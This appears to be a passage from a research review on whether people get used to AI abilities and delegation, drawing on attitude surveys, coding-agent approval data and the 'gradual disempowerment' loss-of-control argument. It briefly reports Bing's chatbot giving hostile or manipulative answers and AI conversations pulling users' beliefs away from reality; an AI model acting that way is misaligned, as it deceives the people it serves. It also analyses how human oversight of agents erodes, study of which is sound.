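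Ganuthula and colleagues separately propose that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of capability, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The formula doesn't include time, so by itself it implies that if a system never improved, its users would be as satisfied in the tenth year as in the first. This resembles psychophysical numbing more than adaptation, and flat satisfaction in a survey could come from either.

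Expectations can also spread from one ability to another. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, told some British participants that AI would soon surpass human intelligence and others that it never would. The 331 people in the analysis then rated how moral they expected AI to be in the near future, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first group averaged 3.20 and the second 2.57. Both groups expected AI to be less moral than the average person. Santoro and Monin included being moral among their distinctively human attributes, so news of AI progress seems to make people value morality more as a human trait and also expect somewhat more of it from machines.

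The closest evidence to a time course is about belief in AI consciousness. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly assigned people to AI systems that did or didn't try to build a relationship with them. A single encounter with a relationship-seeking AI didn't significantly change belief that AI is really conscious (an increase of 0.88 percentage points). After a month of repeated exposure, the increase was 4.93 points, though most participants still thought that AI wasn't conscious. A belief about machines can therefore change measurably within a month, but two measurements are too few to show how the change progresses over time. The shift was also in the opposite direction to the AI effect, since people credited machines with more rather than less.

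In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, which was a good opportunity to see whether people would change their standard for machine intelligence. No survey seems to have asked the public about intelligence both before and after. Late in 2025 *Scientific American* had listed solving PhD-level mathematics among the demands that people had added to that standard since Deep Blue. In October 2026 Pothos and Widdows, in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, were still asking whether chatbots could count as intelligent, but this shows only that the question remains open among psychologists, who have reasons beyond mathematics for asking it.

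Measuring how quickly people get used to new AI abilities would be harder than it was for the weather, because a new AI model usually reaches most of the world at once. Researchers would have to compare people who began using AI at different times, but early users differ from late ones in many other ways. A simpler start would be to ask the same people every few months how surprised they would be if a machine did each thing on a list, including some that machines can already do. The list would have to stay the same even if the early items came to seem dull.

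## How quickly is handing tasks to AI coming to feel normal?

Nobody has measured how quickly people get used to what AI can do, but several organisations have tracked how much people delegate to it, meaning how much they let it do tasks or make decisions that people used to handle. Delegation can become normal as more people do it, as they feel more comfortable with it, or as they stop checking the results. In the United States, where most of the data come from, use has grown quickly but comfort has not. The programmers who use AI most approve fewer of its actions one by one, though they still step in.

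### Use at work and at home

The share of American adults who used AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 19% in August and 21% in November, according to the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Over the same months, the share who never used AI at home fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Growth at home may have slowed towards the end of the year, but the two-point difference between August and November is too small for polls of about 1,100 people to establish.

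Estimates of how many people use AI depend a good deal on the survey question, but every series shows use rising. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew figures in which 21% of American workers did at least some of their work with AI in late 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. NORC found a slightly larger share using it at work every day. The paper also cites a national survey in which 39.4% of adults under 65 had used generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, within two years of ChatGPT's release. Only about half that share were using personal computers three years after those came out.

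By February 2026 about one adult in four used a chatbot daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew reworded its question that year, so the result isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

People also encounter AI without noticing it. In *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that 27% of American adults thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more, while 79% of the AI experts surveyed thought that people in the United States did. The experts may be overestimating, since nearly all of them use chatbots themselves. But AI is also used in social media feeds, health care and financial services, where customers may not notice it. People who don't know that a machine made a decision can't remark on that or judge whether it is acceptable.

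Asking a chatbot a question delegates very little. Using an AI agent delegates more, because the agent can take actions such as running code or sending messages. When Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, studied how its business customers used agents, software engineering made up nearly half of the activity, and no other field made up more than a few per cent (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

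Agents reached ordinary consumers later in 2026. In October, CNA reported that Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. In December, according to Fortune, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Opening an account takes little commitment, though, and the number of accounts doesn't show how many people have let an agent spend their money.

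Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a more detailed record of what people hand over in coding. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each important decision in a session as the person's or the agent's. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%, so people were delegating a wider range of work. Anthropic gives only one average for the split in decisions, so the paper doesn't show whether people were also handing over more of the planning.

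### Are people more comfortable with it?

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether AI's growing role in everyday life makes them mainly concerned, mainly excited, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned, from McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
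| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed people only online until June 2024 and has since included some by phone, but that change can't explain the jump because both surveys were online.

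Overall concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points in three years. Among people aged 50 to 64 it fell by 12, which looks more like getting used to AI than anything else in the table. The share of that older group who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%, so most of those who stopped being mainly concerned must have moved to "equally concerned and excited". Some of these shifts may come from people ageing into and out of each group.

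The flat total is hard to interpret. If people compared the amount of AI in their lives with a fixed memory of life before ChatGPT, concern should have kept rising as use spread. If their baseline instead followed a few years behind, steady growth in use would keep the gap between the baseline and current use steady, and concern would stay about level, as it did. But the result also fits a simpler account, in which most people made up their minds in 2023 and have seen no reason to change them. A question with three possible answers can't show whether people who are still concerned have become more or less so.

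People may also worry about different things now. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Someone could be used to chatbots and still become more worried about finding work.

In a yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup, attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults thought that AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier (Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). Anyone who had looked at the results a year earlier could reasonably have concluded that Americans were getting used to AI, so treating two or three years of data as a trend can be misleading.

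Most other polls cover a single moment, but they found similar attitudes. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026, and in every one, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). The figure was 71% in May (YouGov, 2026) and 64% in October (AP-NORC). The pollsters asked different questions, so the three numbers don't show a rise and a fall. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority also thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

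Americans' attitudes toward AI are a poor guide to those of people elsewhere. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* places Americans among the more pessimistic nationalities. Of the Americans surveyed, 35% called AI's present effect on society negative, 10% called it positive, and most called it mixed. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys from several countries, found that awareness and use of AI were rising steadily, but that the evidence on how feelings about it were changing was mixed.

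### Which decisions should a machine make?

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked Swiss adults about seven specific decisions, so people didn't have to imagine their own examples of AI use. The decisions included whether to grant a loan, invite someone to a job interview, stop a patient's therapy or release a prisoner. The researchers surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 others in July and August 2023. People rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision, then chose how best to divide it between AI and a human. The table gives averages across the seven decisions.

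| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI decision would be "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| An AI decision would be "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| AI should decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI should decide and a human should check | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human should decide with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |

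Acceptance fell most clearly at the extreme, and two-thirds of people still wanted humans and AI to share the work. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven cases, while men's fell significantly only for loans. People with university degrees hardly changed their views.

This is the opposite of what renormalization predicts, but the Swiss had had little chance to get used to the things they were rating. By summer 2023, 45% of them had tried ChatGPT, but few could have had an AI system decide on their therapy or their release from prison. They had seen more news about AI, since the share of Swiss news articles that mentioned it had tripled. The words "AI system" may also have brought something different to mind in 2023. Baumann and colleagues gave both groups the same explanation of AI, with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, but people also interpret a definition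 in light of what they have heard recently. They might have rated AI more harshly because they pictured a more powerful machine, without changing their standard.

Researchers make similar distinctions between tasks in their own work. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed answers from 3,785 PhD students in 107 countries to a survey *Nature* ran in May and June 2025. The students rated their comfort with using AI for five parts of their research. A statistical method sorted them into four groups by their pattern of answers.

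| Share of students | Typical answers |
| --- | --- |
| 44% | Comfortable with AI for following and summarising the literature, much less so for writing, data analysis or designing experiments |
| 34% | Uncomfortable with AI for every task, though less so for the literature |
| 16% | Comfortable with AI for every task |
| 7% | Mostly "don't know" |

Students in their first two years were no more comfortable than those further along. If people took their baseline from the conditions they started with, newcomers who had always had chatbots should have been more comfortable with them. But the tools had been around for only two or three years, and the older students had lived through those years too. More frequent users were consistently less likely to be uncomfortable. Over half of the sample used AI for research at least weekly, and all respondents had chosen to take part, so doctoral students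 in general may feel differently. Angelini and Lyrvall also point out that being comfortable with a use isn't the same as thinking it legitimate.

### The same people, asked again

Pew and the Swiss researchers compared the averages of different samples. For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025), Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues instead re-interviewed the same Dutch adults through 2023. They expected an early moral panic, in which people would see ChatGPT as more powerful and more harmful with each survey.

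People heard about ChatGPT quickly. By January and February, about two months after its release, 56% knew of it. Of those who didn't, 38% had heard of it by the next survey in spring. Another 39% of the rest had heard of it by summer, and 28% of the remainder by autumn. If the people who dropped out of the study were like those who stayed, nearly nine in ten knew of it within a year.

People didn't panic about ChatGPT. Over the year, they came to expect it to have a somewhat smaller effect on society, and their view of that effect became slightly more positive. News coverage rose and then declined. People who read more of it learned about ChatGPT sooner, but their opinions didn't change differently from other people's.

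This is the best evidence that some people got used to a new AI system within months, though the changes were small and could have other causes. By autumn many people had tried ChatGPT or heard from someone who had, and they may have concluded that it was less powerful than the first reports suggested. They would then have been responding to new information rather than getting used to ChatGPT, like the people of Hong Kong when they learned that COVID-19 killed fewer patients than they had feared. About half of the original 2,216 participants had also left by the last survey, which could account for some of the change.

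The Dutch and Swiss results cover different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. The Swiss comparison spans ChatGPT's release, while the Dutch one begins just after it. If unease jumped at the release and then slowly eased, we would see both results. Pew's figures show the jump but no easing overall.

None of these studies asked the same people, year after year, which tasks they would hand to AI. The Knowledge Media Research Center (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany, has designed a panel that could do this. Its questionnaire *AI Trends_Wave6* is the last of six for the same American participants and includes 12 questions on delegation. It also asks people who still don't use AI why not. However, the researchers admitted only people who already used AI or were open to using it soon. So the panel could measure how quickly willing people hand over more, but it would miss people who had firmly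 decided against AI, whose change of mind would be most telling.

### Does use make people comfortable?

In Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* (2025), 71% of people who used generative AI every day called AI just the latest in a long line of technological advances, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Gallup suggested that acceptance might follow as use expanded.

Using AI might make people less worried about it, but a survey taken at one time can't show that. People who aren't worried about AI are the most likely to try it, so users could be less worried than non-users even if using AI changed nobody's mind. The group of users also changes. When an employer requires a reluctant accountant to use AI, her doubts now count in the average for users, so users look more worried on average even though nobody has become more worried.

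Under-30s don't fit Gallup's suggestion well, because they use generative AI more than any other age group and their concern has risen the most. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that even among heavy users, more people expected AI's impact to be negative (34%) than positive (23%). Among people who didn't use AI, the figures were 46% and 11%.

National opinion is also a weak test of whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it. NORC found that the share of people who never used AI at home fell by 13 points in seven months. Even if use explained the whole 36-point gap in Gallup's survey, and all of those people had come to think like daily users, the national figure would have risen by less than five points (0.13 × 36). Fears about jobs could easily hide a change of that size. So some users may be getting used to AI even though the public as a whole isn't becoming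 more positive.

Behaviour and opinion have moved apart, at least among Americans. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 64% planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible, yet daily use at home and at work rose by about half that year. Surveillance produced a similar split, with people using services they disliked because they felt they had little choice. People may feel the same way about AI, since McClain and colleagues found that 59% of adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 55% wanted more control. But people who choose to open a chatbot several times a day are probably getting something they want from it. Many can find AI useful and still think the country is adopting it too fast.

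### Do experienced users stop checking?

Pollsters seldom ask whether people check AI's work, but coding agents leave a record of it. By default, Claude Code used to require the user's approval for each action, though users could switch on automatic approval for a whole session. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

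Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does after one instruction), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent, letting it run and stepping in when something went wrong. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes the same figures as showing that experienced users did not intervene much more often.

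Some evidence supports The Decoder's view. A turn can contain one action or a hundred. In the later study of 400,000 sessions, an instruction from a novice set off about 5 actions on average, and one from an expert about 12. If new and experienced users differ as much as that, newcomers interrupted about 1 time per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times, so supervision per action fell slightly with experience. This comparison is rough because the later study rated people's knowledge of the task, not how long they had used the tool. Also, not every interruption is a check. About a third supplied missing information or a correction, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

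The people with 750 sessions were also unusual. Anthropic included only users who had signed up since 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would rarely get that far. Part of the increase from 20% to 40% may therefore come from cautious people giving up. Measuring how much would require following the same users from their first session.

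Checking less can also be sensible, as long as people still catch the rare serious mistake. Managers reasonably look over less of a new assistant's work when the assistant keeps getting things right. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that most people don't refuse a dangerous command when an AI coding tool asks permission to run it. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, during each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already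 seen 50 or more requests.

Attention can evidently fade within one working session, far faster than in any of the surveys. But nothing the testers approved could harm their own projects, and they might have been more careful if it could. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

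Outside the experiment, users approved 97% of permission requests. An attentive reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. They seem to have kept judging what the agent was going to do after they stopped examining how it did it, which matches the division of decisions in the 400,000 sessions.

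Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who works this way still checks the agent's work, but would miss departures from the plan and faults that the tests didn't cover.

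People may also lose the skills they need to check AI's work. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of their unassisted procedures in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and a randomised trial had found no benefit from such assistance, so it is unclear what the doctors could have come to depend on. Margondai and colleagues also cite a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. The survey compared people at only one time, and careless people may simply be more confident in AI.

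By June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In August Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans, so users who kept the default no longer approved each action. Records of approvals will now be weaker evidence of what people want because they also reflect the company's design choices, as students' Facebook profiles did after Facebook redesigned its privacy settings.

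Even the earlier approvals are ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns companies against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that someone wants the system to decide for them in future. People who click through dozens of requests a day may just be tired of them. Several practitioners objected when an agent did more than they had asked, even though it stayed within the permissions they had given it.

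## Would the public notice a slow transfer of decisions to AI?

Programmers who stop checking an agent's individual actions mostly still decide what it should do. Some researchers fear that whole societies could gradually lose even that control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to seize power.

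Kulveit and colleagues think companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live off oil revenue, for example, depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, organisations that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't, and the survivors would have less reason to look after people.

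Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop a slow transfer of decisions to AI, and answer "Not necessarily". Their main reason is that companies that profit from replacing staff can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, so even people who notice and object lose influence in politics as well as at work. They also describe two ways that people might fail to notice. The economy could grow and people could get richer while making a smaller share of the decisions. And because nobody has ever lived in an economy that didn't need human labour, people may not realise how much that need protects them.

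Other writers expect people to get used to each step. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, welcomes this in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that "after some initial shock, most of us are pretty used to" AI, and that the gradual changes will have added up to something big when people look back in a few decades. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people are used to AI mainly in the sense that they have found ways to ignore it. If so, they may not react to the next big change either.

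In *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, Boyd imagines a churchgoer who learns that AI wrote the pastor's sermon. Boyd thinks readers may find this cringeworthy or exciting but can't yet find it "normal or banal". Over time, Boyd expects more and more people to shrug it off.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of mostly sceptical notes on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, suggests another way that standards could loosen. People who hand more to AI get ahead, then adopt beliefs that justify what they did, such as that it's fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own aims. Self-interest would drive this change, so it could happen faster than one that depends on years of experience.

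### The argument in five premises

Put together, the argument from renormalization to an unnoticed loss of influence runs like this:

1. Decisions pass to AI in small steps, and each step usually makes sense to whoever takes it.
2. People judge each step against the recent past, not against life before AI.
3. Their baseline moves fast enough that the difference never gets big enough to notice.
4. People who notice nothing unusual don't object, so nobody slows or reverses the transfer.
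5. By the time the total is obvious, people have too little influence left to take the decisions back.

The first premise, that decisions would pass to AI gradually, is plausible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes humanity's loss of control as an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational. The second premise, that people's sense of what is normal shifts as conditions change, has good support from evidence about weather, which people experience every week, but much less from evidence about AI. Americans' concern about AI has stayed level, which fits a shifting sense of normal but also fits simpler explanations.

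The fourth premise treats objecting to a change and fighting it as the same thing. Many Americans kept objecting to data collection for years after they had stopped fighting it, so people can notice and object without changing anything.

The fifth premise comes from Kulveit and colleagues and concerns a future that nobody can observe yet. They themselves say that finding the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised is an open research question. If people could take decisions back at any time, noticing late would matter much less.

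Their argument doesn't depend on the second and third premises, because competition could push people aside even if everyone saw it happening. Renormalization would make the problem worse by removing some of the resistance. Most of their argument would therefore still hold if the argument about noticing were disproved.

### Ten points a year, or one

The third premise is about speed, so the ski town arithmetic applies to it. When a condition changes steadily, the gap between the present and people's baseline settles at the yearly change multiplied by the average lag in years.

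Suppose staff at a country's insurers once decided every claim, and the share decided by AI then rises steadily. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the actual share and the share that feels normal.

| Rise in AI's share | Mean lag of 5 years | Mean lag of 1 year | Mean lag of 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points a year | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 point a year | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

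If people's baseline is the average of AI's share of claims two to eight years earlier, the gap doesn't reach 50 points until the eighth year, when AI decides 80% of claims and 30% feels normal.

Suppose that people notice a gap of 10 points or more (an invented threshold, like the 1 °C in the ski town). At 1 point a year, they would need a mean lag of at least ten years to notice, so they would miss the change with any of the lags in the table. AI would take a century to reach the point of deciding every claim, and the present would never feel much different from normal. At 10 points a year, the whole transfer would take only ten years. People would find the change startling with a lag of five years, but they would never notice it with a lag of six months.

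A rise of 10 points a year is plausible. The share of Americans who used AI daily at home rose at a rate of about 12 points a year during 2025, though using a chatbot is a much smaller step than letting it settle a claim.

Whether the public would notice depends on how fast decisions move to AI compared with how fast people adjust, and nobody seems to have measured how fast people adjust to delegation. The mean lag of nearly five years comes from people's comments on the weather. During the pandemic, emotional language faded within weeks and general distress eased within months. If decisions moved to AI at 10 points a year, a five-year lag would suggest that people would notice, while a lag of weeks or months would suggest that they wouldn't. Nobody has measured how large a change must be for people to notice it, either.

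The nearest evidence comes from small tasks. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people used an AI system that planned and sent emails for them. Their average comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8 out of 7 as its behaviour became more predictable. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment by K. Bauer and colleagues in which participants made decisions over several rounds with the help of a system's predictions. As the rounds went on, they became less likely to overrule a wrong prediction. When the researchers took the system away, participants did worse than a control group that had never had it.

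Both studies suggest that people can get used to delegating a task over the course of a single experiment. But rounds of an experiment, like the blue dots, are hard to convert into years. Someone's comfort with their own email assistant also shows little about what share of insurance claims they would expect AI to decide.

### How delegation differs from the weather

If people took as long to get used to delegation as they do to changed temperatures, they would notice a fast transfer. But the two differ in several ways, so it is risky to assume the lag is the same.

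People often choose to delegate decisions to AI and like the results, whereas nobody chooses a warm winter. This probably makes a transfer harder to notice, because people have less reason to remark on something that they picked and that saves them time. It may also remove the low mood that persisted in the American temperature study after people stopped commenting on the weather. A customer has nothing to feel bad about when software settles their insurance claim correctly in a minute. The effect is weaker when one person chooses and another lives with the result. For example, an insurer may be pleased with its software while the people whose claims it rejects are not.

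Delegation also often happens in jumps, when a company releases a product or changes a default setting, and this makes it easier to notice. Suppose AI's share of claims rises by 10 points on one day each year, and people's baseline moves toward the current share at a rate proportional to the gap between them, with a mean lag of six months. The gap still averages 5 points, but it reaches about 11.6 just after each jump. If people notice gaps above 10 points, they would notice this one for about four weeks a year. That would give campaigners and journalists a short opening that a smooth rise would not. A company could avoid this attention by spreading the change over twelve monthly updates.

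Delegation is also uneven, whereas a warm winter affects everyone in a county. A national rise of 1 point a year could be a rise of 10 points a year in a tenth of occupations and none in the rest. If baselines lag by five years, people in the affected occupations would feel a gap of 50 points, compared with 5 nationally, so someone is more likely to notice. People whose own work hasn't changed also keep the older baseline, and may be shocked by what their neighbours take for granted. But the people who notice may be too few, or too scattered, for anyone else to listen.

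AI also makes some decisions without the people affected knowing. Suppose claimants can tell that AI was involved in only one case in five. After eight years at 10 points a year, they would believe that AI decided 16% of claims when it decided 80%. With a five-year lag, the gap between the share they believed and the share they were used to would be 10 points instead of 50. This makes a transfer much harder to notice while it is happening, but people also can't get used to something they don't know about. If a newspaper published the true figure, the share they believed AI decided would jump by 64 points overnight. The Snowden disclosures had a similar effect, and Wikipedia readers became more cautious at once.

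Delegation to AI has no measuring instrument comparable to the thermometer. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many of the systems they worry about have no external reference points for measuring how well those systems serve people. Even counting the decisions is hard. Boyd describes Maven, an American military system that uses AI to identify targets. A person approves each strike, but news reports suggest that operators have far too little time to verify the information. A count based on who gave final approval would record every strike as a human decision. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues more generally that researchers have to find out where delegation happens rather than assume it, because people sometimes rely too much on machines and sometimes reject them after seeing one mistake. Without a way to measure delegation, a transfer is harder to notice, and journalists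 can't report that AI made more decisions this year than in any year since records began. Headlines of that kind give people a longer baseline for judging heat.

Finally, unlike the weather, an AI assistant may change the standards its user judges it by. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which every person has an assistant. The assistant acts on a running average of its user's past values, which pulls the user back towards those values. The stronger the pull, the more slowly people's values change when society does. If real assistants worked like this, they would slow renormalization and make a transfer easier to notice. But the paper also cites an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views towards the model's. An assistant that presented delegation as ordinary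 could therefore speed up renormalization. The mathematical model contains no data about real users, so it is unknown whether assistants would slow renormalization or speed it up.

### Why people might notice after all

Most of these differences make a slow transfer harder to notice, but there is a serious case that the public would notice. The transfer is starting when Americans are already wary of AI. They became wary before AI was making many decisions in most people's lives, so people don't need to feel a gap before they worry.

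Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, bases an objection to the gradual scenarios on this ability to look ahead. Jedlička argues that in these scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies reflect on what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. They also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money, and expecting powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before it arrives. Someone who thinks that letting AI decide 1% more claims a year will end with AI deciding all of them can object to the first 1%.

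The moving-baseline model leaves this out because it assumes people only look back. Climate change offers some support for Jedlička, since Americans became more worried about it in the same years that they stopped remarking on unusual temperatures, but decades of worry have not led to a quick response. Jedlička uses historical comparisons to show what could happen and doesn't estimate how likely it is or how soon it might happen.

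Visible incidents can also draw people's attention back. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began calling itself Sydney and giving some users hostile or manipulative answers, which spread on social media and became news. Kulveit and colleagues report that AI companies now usually modify their models to prevent this behaviour. A few weeks of attention were enough in this case because a few companies could fix the problem. Attention to hurricanes faded about as quickly, and incidents may help less when the remedy needs a law or an international agreement. Incidents also arise from failures, so a transfer in which AI decides well would produce few of them.

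*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow risk is easier to handle because people will understand it much better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This assumes that people will recognise the problem as it develops, but they may not if their sense of what is normal shifts along with it. The argument is therefore more convincing for governments and researchers who keep records than for a public that relies on its own sense of normal.

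The same notes raise the question of whether the transfer would be bad at all. People are often selfish or incompetent, and an AI system that really had their interests at heart might decide better. If so, people may be silent because they are satisfied, as many users of email assistants seem to be. This is a fair objection to treating every delegated decision as a loss, but satisfaction is weak evidence that a delegation is serving someone well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research finding that users rated real conversations with Claude favourably even when their beliefs, values or actions had moved further from reality. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people similarly trust an assistant that agrees with them even when both are wrong about the world.

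### How to detect a shift that nobody remarks on

People may stop commenting either because they are satisfied or because their sense of normal has changed, so counts of comments can't distinguish the two. To do that, researchers need measures that don't shift with people's sense of normal.

Pollsters already repeat identical questions for years, but a question such as "Is AI making too many decisions?" invites people to compare the present with a baseline that may have moved. The answers could hold steady while the share of insurance claims decided by AI rose from 10% to 80%. Asking for quantities would be better: "Out of every ten insurance claims, how many should a person decide?" and then "How many do you think a person decides now?" If both answers fell together, people's standard would be shifting with their beliefs about what was happening. If only the second fell, they would be noticing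 the change and still objecting to it.

The main drawback of repeating a poll question is that a slow shift takes years to detect. Two polls of 1,000 people can reliably detect a difference of about 4.4 points, so an opinion that shifts by 1 point a year takes more than four years to show up. Pollsters also have to keep the wording the same, even when they could improve it. The polls would still miss changes in what people understand by the words, which may explain part of the fall in acceptance among the Swiss. A panel, which interviews the same people each time, would show who had changed their minds, but it costs more.

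Researchers can avoid the word "AI" by using a fixed vignette that describes one arrangement exactly, such as "Software rejects a claim for a flooded kitchen. No employee has read the claim, and the customer can't ask for one to read it." Each year they would ask people how acceptable this is and, separately, how surprised they would be to hear of it. If people's surprise fell but their disapproval didn't, they would have got used to the practice without accepting it. A matching vignette in which an employee rejects the claim would show whether people had just become more or less angry with insurers.

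Vignettes are cheap to add to an existing survey. But researchers have to write them before knowing which decisions will matter, so many will turn out to be about the wrong ones, and researchers must keep using even those that come to seem dated. Vignettes also can't show how common an arrangement is. People may read more into the same words later, as the injured cellist might have when she rated a stranger's life for the second time.

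Boyd's council treats people's gut reactions to new uses of AI as a starting point for ethics, while accepting that they "may provoke more than they prove". Asking people about vignettes would at least record those reactions. If Boyd is right that people will become indifferent, researchers can collect the early answers only now.

**Behavioural records.** People's behaviour may change without any change in what they say. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had written for public software projects over about seven months in 2025. Reviewers approved 30.5% of the code in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. About half became more approving, and just over a quarter became less so. Their comments stayed about as varied, as technical and as likely to ask for a change, so anyone who judged the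 reviewers' care by those measures would have thought nothing had changed.

Approval of code written by people didn't rise over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code got better. The rise in approval of that code followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against newer AI models having written better code. Teams could still have learned to use their agents better. The best check would be whether the approved code later had more faults, but the data don't include that.

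Most such records belong to companies, which may not share them, though public code is an exception. Records of use also can't show whether people are losing anything. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that someone who lets AI write all of their code isn't necessarily disempowered. It suggests interviewing users and planting errors that an attentive reviewer should catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Planted errors take up reviewers' time and could do harm if nobody removes the ones that get through. A commenter adds that such tests focus on mistakes that are easy to plant. They would miss an official who spots a fault but does nothing for fear of legal liability.

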